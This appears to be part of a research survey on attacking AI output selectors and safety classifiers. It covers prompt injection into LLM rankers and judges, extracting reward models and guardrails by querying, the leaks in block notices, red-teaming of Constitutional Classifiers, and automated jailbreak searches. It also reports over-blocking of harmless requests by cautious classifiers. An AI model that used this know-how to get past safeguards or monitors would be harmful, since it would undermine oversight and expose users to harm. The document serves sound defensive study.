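The two Flan-T5 models resisted the attacks, which succeeded at most about 7% of the time when the models chose between two documents or among four. When asked to order a whole list, the models failed to give valid answers even without an attack, so their resistance in that setting is unknown. Both models use an older design in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design helps the models detect text that does not fit,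 but they did not test this explanation. Flan-T5 XL also ranked documents almost as well as much larger models when it was not under attack.

The researchers also measured the damage to a complete search system, using a standard score for the quality of the top ten results. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.73 without an attack and 0.07 under the most damaging one. Plain keyword search scored 0.51, so the attacked system was far worse than one with no language model. This was a worst case, because the researchers planted text in every irrelevant document among the 100 candidates, while a real attacker would usually control only a few.

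Attackers can also optimise planted text on one model and use it against another. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses white-box access to an open model to find text that makes a judge choose a particular answer, wherever that answer appears in the list. Text developed on Llama 3 8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. Both target models are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

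The same survey describes an attack that a chatbot user could use to influence the text a judge reads without writing any of it. The user only needs a prompt that tells the language model to insert emojis into its own harmful answer, which makes the answer harder for the judge to assess.

These results apply most directly to products that choose among material from different people, such as search results, shop listings or job applications, because an outsider can write a whole candidate and add text to that one alone. In best-of-N, one language model writes all the candidates. Text planted in a page that the model reads might appear in all of them or none, and either way no candidate gains a clear advantage. The attacker would do better with text that makes the judge favour a particular kind of answer, such as one that recommends the attacker's product, as long as at least one candidate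 is of that kind.

The design of the scorer also matters. Yin and colleagues excluded rankers that score one document at a time, as most reward models do. Because a reward model returns a number rather than a written verdict, planted text that demands to be chosen may have little effect. The unrelated sentences that Tamber and colleagues inserted rarely raised a reward model's score, but they contained no instructions, so the test doesn't show how a reward model would respond to text that demands a high score.

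## Can the selector be copied by querying it?

Most of the searches described so far used thousands of scores per answer, but a user of a finished product usually sees none. An attacker can get around this by building a surrogate of the selector and scoring text with that instead. Building the surrogate from the product's own responses is called extraction, or model stealing. How hard this is depends partly on how much each response reveals.

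### What each response reveals

The information an attacker gains from a response is measured in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A response with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, and less if the attacker could partly predict it.

| What the system reveals | Most information per query |
|---|---|
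| A score from 0.00 to 1.00 for each of four candidates | 26.6 bits |
| A score from 0.00 to 1.00 for one answer | 6.7 bits |
| Four candidates in order of score | 4.6 bits |
| Four candidates with the winner marked | 2 bits |
| Whether the system blocked the answer | 1 bit |
| Only the winner of four candidates | 0.92 bits |

A block notice usually carries much less than one bit. If the system blocks a share b of queries, the average information is

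−b·log₂ b − (1−b)·log₂(1−b)

Learning whether a prompt was blocked reveals 1 bit if the system blocks such prompts 50% of the time, but only about 0.08 bits if it blocks them 1% of the time. An attacker who sends ordinary prompts therefore learns little from each one. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes extraction attacks that exploit this difference by choosing queries on which the attacker's current surrogate model is uncertain.

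A block notice also hides the rejected text, and often doesn't show whether the language model, a guard model or the selector caused the block. An attacker can more easily learn which prompts lead to a block than which answers do.

The last row of the table is the upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved for the KL divergence of best-of-4, converted into bits. One winning answer can't reveal more than this about the selector, because the selector affects the output only by changing how likely each answer is. With 16 candidates, the bound rises to 2.65 bits. But to get the full amount, the attacker would have to know how often the language model writes each answer without the selector, so in practice a winning answer is harder to use than a block notice.

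Even small leaks help an attacker who has a short list of possible selectors. Working out which of 1,000 public reward models a product uses takes about 10 bits of information. To get that much, an attacker would have to see at least 11 winning answers from best-of-4, or learn whether each of at least 124 queries was blocked if the system blocks 1% of them. Real attacks would need more. An attacker who identifies a public model can then download it, whereas training a copy from scratch takes far more information.

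### An email filter that exposed its scores

Numeric scores leak the most information about a selector. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for attacking an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote spam scores into email headers, the technical data that most readers never see. The researchers collected these scores and trained a copy of the scoring model on them. They could then study the copy to learn what gave an email a favourable score.

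MITRE added the flaw to its public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on March 30, 2020, as *CVE-2019-20634*. The entry rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, partly because the attack was complex. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that the researchers used what they learned to get malicious emails past the live system. Neither MITRE's entry nor the company's reply gives a success rate or a measure of how closely the copy matched.

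Proofpoint argued in *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the copy was of limited use. The copied engine was one of several, and the vast majority of customers also used a newer one that updated in real time and scored emails differently for each recipient. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The exposed score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the engine was not used to detect viruses or other malware.

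Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, but its points are specific and would make an attack harder. Someone who copies one engine still doesn't know what results the others will give. Frequent updates make a copy outdated, but how quickly depends on how much each update changes the scores, which the company did not disclose. Proofpoint also acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of the product.

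Outsiders could obtain the scores by emailing an address that did not exist, because a customer's mail server could return an error message with the header attached. Customers mostly used the header to see scoring results in their other systems, and Proofpoint said that removing it would not make the filter less effective. A runtime selector could leak its scores in the same way if they appear in logs, debugging tools or error messages that its developers did not expect outsiders to see.

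### What the chosen answer gives away

Hiding the scores does not completely hide the selector's preferences. Let p(y) be the probability that the language model writes answer y as a single candidate, q(y) the probability that the system delivers it, and F(y) the share of the language model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. If scores are continuous, F(y) is the answer's rank, and selection multiplies its probability by the density of the winner's rank given earlier:

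q(y) / p(y) = N · F(y)^(N−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same formula. The table shows the factor for answers at different points in the selector's ranking.

| Score percentile of the answer | Factor with 4 candidates | Factor with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 90th | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 50th | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 10th | 0.004 | almost 0 |

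With four candidates, an answer that appears 3.9 times as often as it would without selection must be near the 99th percentile. This ratio rises with the percentile whenever there is more than one candidate, so an attacker can rank answers without knowing how many candidates the system generates. With 16 candidates, the best answers are easier to tell from good ones, but average answers almost never appear, so the attacker learns little about how the selector ranks them.

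Short answers make the leak easy to see. Suppose a language model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise. Best-of-4 returns "yes" 97% of the time if the selector scores "yes" higher, but only 13% of the time if it scores "no" higher. An attacker who initially considers both equally likely, asks the question twice and gets "yes" both times can be about 98% sure that the selector scores "yes" higher.

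The calculation works only because the attacker knows the 60%. Without samples from the unfiltered language model, they can't tell whether an answer is common because the selector tends to pick it or because the model often generates it. Asking the product to regenerate an answer doesn't help, since the new answer has also been through the selector. An attacker might get unfiltered samples if the product runs on a model with public weights, or if the developer also sells direct access to that model. But any difference between that model and the product's in hidden instructions, sampling settings or version would look like an effect of the selector.

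Longer answers rarely repeat, so an attacker can't count them. They would have to train a model to tell delivered answers from unfiltered ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove that this can work in principle. They studied how to build training data for reward models, not how to attack them. In their setting, each comparison pairs a best-of-N winner with an independent sample from the same language model. With unlimited data, a model trained with the usual Bradley-Terry penalty learns to score an answer by log(q/p), plus a constant for each prompt. For continuous scores, this is

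log N + (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant

Because the score rises with F, the copy ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as the selector does, even though it was built without any scores.

When data is limited, each choice reveals more about the selector if it is made among more candidates. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on choices made by Skywork-Reward-V2, from the same family of reward models that gibberish fooled in the earlier experiments. Training on 2,048 choices among 16 candidates gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 choices between two. Generating the candidates took twice as much computing, but in an attack the product would do that computing. The experiment was easier than a real attack because each training pair included a candidate that had lost.

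Having more candidates per choice can also make a copy less accurate, because the winners then come from a narrow part of the ranking. In a test on synthetic data, a model trained on 131,072 choices between two options was up to 10% more accurate than one trained on choices among eight. This effect did not appear in the experiments with real language models.

### Inferring a reward from a model's behaviour

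A similar comparison can recover preferences that a language model learned in training. RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the difference between a model's outputs before and after training reflects the reward model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this difference to audit trained models for reward hacking. They trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer when it was mixed with four answers from the earlier version.

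The researchers tested this with five known reward models, so they could compare each reconstruction with the original. The two ranked 84% to 88% of answer pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. On average, 91% of the answers that one placed in its top tenth were also in the other's top tenth. For one model, agreement rose from 80% with 5,000 training examples to 88% with 50,000, then barely changed with 100,000. The limiting factor seemed to be the outputs from the two models being compared, not the size of the network.

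These experiments did not include a runtime selector, and they needed outputs from both versions of the language model. But they matter for products whose developers use one reward model for both training and selection, because the language model's outputs may then reveal some of the selector's preferences, even if nobody outside the company sees a score. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* that an attacker can also infer a safety reward from an aligned model's behaviour.

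Beigi and colleagues prove that this kind of reconstruction can recover a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, which Bradley-Terry training also leaves undetermined. A copy based on such comparisons could therefore help an attacker predict the winner under best-of-N, but could not reveal a threshold filter's cut-off. To find the cut-off, the attacker would need scores or notices that an output was blocked.

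### Did an $85 attack copy commercial guardrails?

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) claim in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* to have copied the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees to the chatbots' providers. If that rate accurately measured how well they copied a separate filter, almost anyone could afford to copy one.

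The attack trained a surrogate, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to write responses, and used the commercial chatbot to rate each one from 0 to 6 for safety, quality and resemblance to what the chatbot itself would have written. These ratings were the chatbot's answers to a question, not the output of any filter that might check its responses, so they do not show that such a filter can be copied by querying it. The surrogate may have learned the chatbot's judgement of good behaviour instead. In another version, the surrogate learned directly from the chatbot's responses, which would combine the effects of the language model and any filter.

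The 0.92 figure is no better as evidence. It comes from a multiple-choice quiz on nine philosophical and ethical topics, which doesn't measure whether the surrogate and a filter would block the same outputs. The surrogate was a chatbot that its developer had already trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it might have done well on the quiz before the attack. Yao and colleagues do not report its earlier score.

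In another, more direct test of harmfulness, the researchers used the guard model Llama Guard to score responses from each chatbot and its copy. Lower scores meant safer responses.

| Chatbot | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: copy | Prompt injections: original | Prompt injections: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
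| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT was less safe than the original, scoring eight times as high. It was still safer than copies made with two earlier extraction methods, the better of which scored 0.254. The copies came closer to the originals on prompt injections, where GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, rated the copy of ChatGPT as safer than the original. The copies learned some of the chatbots' behaviour but did not reliably reproduce their protection.

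The researchers also tested whether the surrogates could tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. The surrogates were right 84% to 90% of the time and missed 15% to 27% of the malicious prompts. These figures measure how often the surrogates were right, which is different from how often they agreed with the chatbot, because a perfect copy of a filter would also copy its mistakes.

The study is better evidence that someone can cheaply train a small model to imitate part of a commercial chatbot's behaviour than that someone can copy a filter. The $85 excludes the cost of the four workstation graphics cards the researchers used. To show that they had copied a filter, they would need to compare the surrogate's decisions with those of a product with a known filter, on outputs neither had seen.

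### What a copy is worth

A surrogate is useful to an attacker mainly because it saves queries to the live system, which a direct search needs for every attempt. The attack by Tamber and colleagues that replaced words with plausible alternatives needed roughly 12,000 scores per answer. If building a surrogate took 50,000 queries, that would be about as many as four such searches use. Later searches would need no queries, so the provider would have no chance to notice them.

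The text still has to work on the real selector, and the earlier evidence on transfer was mixed. A surrogate trained on the target's responses should match the target's preferences more closely than an unrelated public model does, so transfer is more likely but not guaranteed.

A surrogate can help an attacker even if it isn't very reliable. If one in 20 texts that fool the surrogate also fools the product, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success. Those 20 queries are far fewer than a search from scratch would need, and the attacker only has to see whether each attempt worked.

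A rival company might want the copy for its own products. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), extraction can reduce a model's commercial value and weaken intellectual property protection. A selector may be trained on years of human comparisons or customer feedback, such as the clicks Chai used to train its reward model. A rival could use the copy to train a language model as well as to select outputs. When Beigi and colleagues trained language models with their reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' outputs to the original models' 48% of the time on average.

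### Agreement on ordinary inputs and near the boundary

Researchers usually judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of test inputs on which it gives the same result as the original. High fidelity can be misleading. If a filter blocks 1% of ordinary outputs, a copy that never blocks anything has 99% fidelity on those outputs, but it would be useless to an attacker because it gives no information about what the filter blocks.

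The attacker mainly needs the copy to be accurate near the decision boundary, where a small change in the text would change the outcome. The boundary is the cut-off for a threshold filter, and for best-of-N it is the point where a harmful candidate and the best harmless one score equally. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* notes that a copy can be accurate enough to be useful and still miss the original's exact boundary.

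In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) tested how much a copy's agreement with the original model leaves undetermined. They copied classifiers for text, medical images and census data, then made many variants of each copy by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its connections. The text classifier labelled the sentiment of financial news, and its copies agreed with the original on 92% to 94% of inputs. Even with at most 3% of connections switched off, at least one variant gave a different label from the copy on 14% to 32% of inputs.

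The measure counts an input if even one of the 500 variants at each setting disagrees, so any one variant may have disagreed less often. On chest X-rays, at least 30% of images had some disagreement, but no single variant disagreed with the copy on more than about 4% of them. Different variants made their unusual decisions on different images, so an attacker with one high-fidelity copy can't tell which of its decisions the original shares.

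In one respect, copying a selector is probably harder for a real attacker than it was in the experiments, because each copy had the same design as its original, and a real attacker may not know the design. The classifiers were also small, the variants did not come from separate attacks, and none of the models was a reward model. Baltz and colleagues leave open whether attacks developed on one variant would work on another or on the original.

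When an attacker searches for text that scores well on a copy, the search favours text the copy overrates, just as best-of-N favours answers its scorer overrates. Suppose a filter has a cut-off of 2 and the copy's scores are usually within 0.3 points of the original's. The copy can then predict most decisions on ordinary answers, which score well above or below 2, but a harmful answer that scores 2.1 on the copy might fail on the original. The attacker can aim for a higher score to leave a margin, but a long search is likely to find text that only the copy overrates. Close agreement on ordinary answers gives little assurance that the two will agree on very different text, such as gibberish.

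An attacker can correct some of these errors by occasionally testing promising text on the real system and retraining the copy on the results. These tests are most informative when the outcome is uncertain, which is also where the attacker most needs the copy to be accurate. However, each test requires another query, and an update to the selector can move the boundary again.

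## What carries over from attacks on safety classifiers?

Companies have tested safety classifiers against determined attackers for much longer than anyone has publicly tested a reward model that selects outputs. Anthropic has paid outsiders to spend thousands of hours attacking its classifiers, and a British government institute has attacked them too. The results help predict how well a reward model would resist attack. But the two kinds of model learn different things and give attackers different feedback, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

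### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's best-documented safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), places two guard models around a language model. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the language model's output. The safeguard was designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on most of the forbidden questions in a field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is much less useful.

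Training the classifiers starts with a written list of rules, called a constitution, that sorts topics into permitted and restricted. One version permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and reword these examples, combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add many ordinary harmless texts so the classifiers learn what to allow. If a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

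The output classifier can stop a response midway. After each token, it estimates

p_t = P(the complete answer is harmful | its first t tokens)

and the system cuts off the response as soon as p_t passes a fixed cut-off. During training, every opening portion of a harmful answer carries the label "harmful", and the penalty at each position is the one described earlier for guard models. Because the system can't take back a decision to stop, the outcome depends on the highest p_t so far. The researchers therefore gradually shift the training from the individual estimates to this running maximum.

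The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, as in best-of-N selection. Here the classifier overestimates harm, so the error blocks a harmless answer instead of letting a harmful one through. Longer answers give the classifier more chances to make this error.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false blocks. On one collection of ordinary conversations, for example, the safeguard could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points.

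### What the first tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They knew how the system was built and tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Across all attempts, the most successful tester got six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

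The prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. One report looked like a complete success until the researchers traced it to a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the testers' prompts with different parts of the safeguard switched on. The attack success rate was 14% with only the language model's own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. A model with no safety training gave a useful harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because testers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were of little use.

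An improved version of the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations (0.38 percentage points) and required 23.7% more computation. The 95% is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the attacks came from an automated collection and no paid testers tried to adapt to the new version.

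### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses exposed by further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the language model to disguise its answer. The output classifier received only the answer, so it sometimes couldn't interpret a disguised one.

Disguising an attack also makes the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two disguised attacks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

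The main change was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation. It needed more compute, so the next version added a lighter classifier that screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. It takes a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes internally while it writes, so it adds almost no computation.

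The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
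| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone and refused about one query in 2,000. The gain in security is less certain because testers found few vulnerabilities, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

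No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Expert attackers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### A prompted classifier and an automated attack

A purpose-built guard model is not always better than a general language model with good instructions. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared ShieldGemma, a guard model with public weights, with a classifier they made by giving a language model a prompt and a few worked examples. The prompted classifier did better across three kinds of attack and two sets of harmful requests. It reduced the attack success rate to zero on the set about catastrophic misuse.

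Sharma and colleagues found the reverse for their Constitutional Classifiers, which resisted more jailbreaks than three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two results are compatible because the Constitutional Classifiers had training data built around the rules and attacks in question, while ShieldGemma did not. What a classifier has learned about the specific danger seems to matter more than whether its developers call it a guard model.

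McKenzie and colleagues also designed a black-box attack on layered safeguards that raised the success rate against the prompted classifiers from zero to 71%.

The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them. In February 2026, its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search got past leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI by observing only whether they blocked each input. The work took months of development and hundreds of thousands of queries, on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account with that many blocked requests would probably be closed. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem and advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

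### Claude Fable 5's classifiers

The most eventful public test of a classifier safeguard began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic added classifiers to flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

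Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this range of requests a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak has to cross the whole margin before it reaches anything dangerous. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers, but some subjects were severely affected. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals were counted as wrong answers.

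Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing before the launch. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful requests an outside partner made using 30 public jailbreak techniques. But those techniques were not designed for the new classifiers, and UK AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

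Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. By this account, the attackers had entered the safety margin without reaching the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

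The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a variation on it. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". The announcement doesn't include the center's methods or figures, so it is hard to know how much weight that judgement deserves.

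In August, Anthropic reduced the margin for biology. It rewrote the rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. It gives no measurement of how well the new classifier resists jailbreaks.

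### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over the Amazon report showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge a jailbreak. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it developed with partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The rating combines four scores:

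- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the rating is zero whatever the other scores are. Otherwise the four scores determine a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

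### Where guard models and reward models differ

Constitutional Classifiers are a favourable case for the defender because they have a narrow task, private weights and extensive training on attacks. A typical reward model has none of these advantages, as the table shows.

| | Guard model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained meaning of the score | The chance that a text is forbidden | How an answer compares with others to the same prompt |
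| Breadth of task | One or a few kinds of harm, often with written rules | Anything people might prefer, on any subject |
| Adversarial training | Central to Constitutional Classifiers, but varies among other models | Not part of standard training on comparisons, though researchers have tried it |
| Can the answer be "none of these"? | Yes, it can reject every candidate | Not under best-of-N, unless developers add a cut-off or train it to reject |
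| Availability of weights | Private for Anthropic's classifiers, public for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard | Public for the Skywork models and those from Chai and OpenHands, private for Anthropic's scoring model |

If experts and automated searches can get past classifiers that have all the advantages in the middle column, a reward model with public weights and no adversarial training is unlikely to resist a similar effort. A guard model's failures are therefore better evidence about selectors than its successes. The comparison is limited because a harmful answer gets past a guard model if the classifier misses it, but under best-of-N it also has to beat the other candidates.

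### Which lessons apply to selectors?

Training on attacks should help a reward model, but probably less than it helps a guard model. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers became more robust with more training data, more kinds of rewording and a larger underlying model. They could generate relevant attacks because written rules defined what counted as harmful. A bank could write similar rules about fraud, but it couldn't list every way one answer about a disputed charge might be worse than another. Training against some flaws may also leave others untouched, since in the tests of legal answers described earlier, one reward model caught one kind of flaw almost every time but usually missed a closely related one.

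The benefit of reading the question with the answer is harder to transfer, because most reward models already do this and a user can still reword the prompt to change how answers score. An exchange classifier also reads the attacker's words, but Anthropic trained it on hostile prompts. The useful lesson for reward models is to include hostile prompts in training and check that the ranking of the same two answers doesn't change when the prompt is reworded.

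A safety margin requires a score with a fixed meaning. If a guard model's estimates are accurate, lowering its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 means blocking anything with more than a 10% chance of being forbidden. A reward model's scores have no absolute scale, so raising its cut-off does not correspond to a known level of risk. Best-of-N has no margin, and developers who want one would have to train the scorer to recognise unacceptable answers or add a guard model.

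Anthropic's quick response to the Amazon report would also be difficult to repeat with a reward model. A company can retrain a guard model for one kind of request and count how many more harmless requests it blocks. Retraining a reward model to fix one exploit can change its rankings on any subject. Any damage would be harder to notice, because users would receive slightly worse answers instead of block notices. If the company also uses the reward model to train its language model, it has to decide whether to repeat that training.

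Cunningham and colleagues' results on combining scorers probably do transfer. The errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination resisted more attacks than either alone. The probe uses the language model's internal activations, so a text that fools a classifier that processes only the text won't necessarily fool the probe. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can also give very different scores to strange text, as the earlier experiment with random seeds showed. But none of these studies tested a probe alongside a reward model, and a probe trained to detect weapons questions would not detect a made-up bank deadline.

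Disguising a harmful answer in riddles or code may work less well against best-of-N than against a classifier, because the answer has to outscore any plain refusal in the same batch, and a reward model that has learned to favour clear writing may rank it low. That protection disappears if the prompt makes the language model disguise every candidate.

Selectors can have a software error similar to the one in the first bounty program. A correct decision is useless if the product has already shown the text or carried out the action. Best-of-N avoids the exact error because it finishes the candidates before comparing them. But a product that displays a draft while generating alternatives, or an agent that acts before its reviewer responds, could fail in the same way.

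Anthropic's severity scale suits attacks in which a user obtains dangerous help, including through a selector, but it was not designed for attacks by third parties. If a seller's hidden text made a shopping assistant recommend an inferior product to thousands of people, the rating would be zero because the seller gained no ability to carry out cyberattacks, even though customers lost money. Breadth, ease of use and discoverability would still be worth measuring, but the first score would have to reflect victims' losses as well as what the attacker learns to do.

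### Is a hidden decision harder to attack?

Attacks on classifiers may well make selectors look more vulnerable than they are. UK AISI's search relied on seeing which inputs the classifiers blocked. Under best-of-N, users aren't told when the selector rejects an output, so an attacker can't easily tell why an attempt failed.

Randomness makes the attacker's search even harder. An input classifier normally makes the same decision every time for the same text, so one query is enough to test a change. A product that uses best-of-N generates new candidates for each query, so its answers to the same prompt can vary. Suppose one version of a prompt gets a harmful answer on 10% of queries and another on 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an attacker would need about 200 answers to each version. A search that compares 1,000 versions could take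 around 200,000 queries instead of 1,000.

This is a real advantage, but mainly when the attacker has to develop the whole attack on the live product. It matters much less if the attacker has a good surrogate or the developers have published the selector, as Chai and OpenHands did.

An attacker can also learn more from a delivered answer than from a block notice, including whether the language model refused, misunderstood the request or gave part of the forbidden information. The attacker can't separate the selector's preferences from the language model's behavior this way, but may not need to if small changes to the prompt steadily produce more useful harmful answers.

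Some selectors reveal their decisions. A threshold filter that refuses gives the same kind of signal as a guard model, and some coding tools show users the score. Companies may also face pressure to make hidden safeguards visible. Anthropic initially planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some questions about AI development without telling users, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company switched to a visible fallback after an intense backlash.

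Hidden decisions can also make attacks harder for the defender to notice. Each time a guard model blocks a request, it creates a record, and a long run of blocks can lead a company to investigate or close an account. Best-of-N creates no comparable record when a harmful candidate loses. Unless the developers save the losing candidates and look for patterns in them, an attacker could test prompts for weeks while the product appeared to be answering normally.

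## Can outsiders make the selector reject good answers or learn bad preferences?

An attacker can plant text in a prompt or document that makes the selector reject good answers. This either denies the user an answer or forces the system to generate more candidates, so the attacker can gain even if no harmful answer gets past the selector. If developers retrain the selector on user feedback, hostile users can also change which answers it scores highly.

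### False blocks without an attacker

Safeguards reject some harmless requests even without an attack. In tests reported in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%.

The rate can be much higher if developers choose to be cautious. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026, it announced an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85% and said that questions such as those about lab results and symptoms should now go through. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what share of all requests the classifiers had diverted, or exactly how many of those were harmless.

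The blocks described in the announcement came from Anthropic's choice of a wide safety margin, not from an attack. But a wide margin probably makes it easier for an attacker to cause false blocks, because the planted text doesn't have to look very dangerous.

### Planting text that causes a false block

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how easily an attacker could cause false blocks. Many programs insert a user's question into a fixed template before sending it to the model. The researchers assumed that the attacker could change this template, either through a flaw in the user's software or by tricking people into adopting a malicious one. They searched for short text that would make a safeguard reject harmless questions on many subjects.

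The table shows the results when the text came at the end of the request. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had no separate guard model in these tests, so their figures are refusal rates.

| Safeguard | How the attacker developed the text | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box access | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box access | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box access | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box access | 15.5% |
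| Llama Guard 2 | Transfer from Llama Guard 3 | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | Transfer from Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

Only about 30 characters of English words made Llama Guard 3 block 97% of requests. However, the attack requires a lot of access. Someone who can change files on a user's computer could often just break the software, so the main advantage of false blocks is that they look like an ordinary fault.

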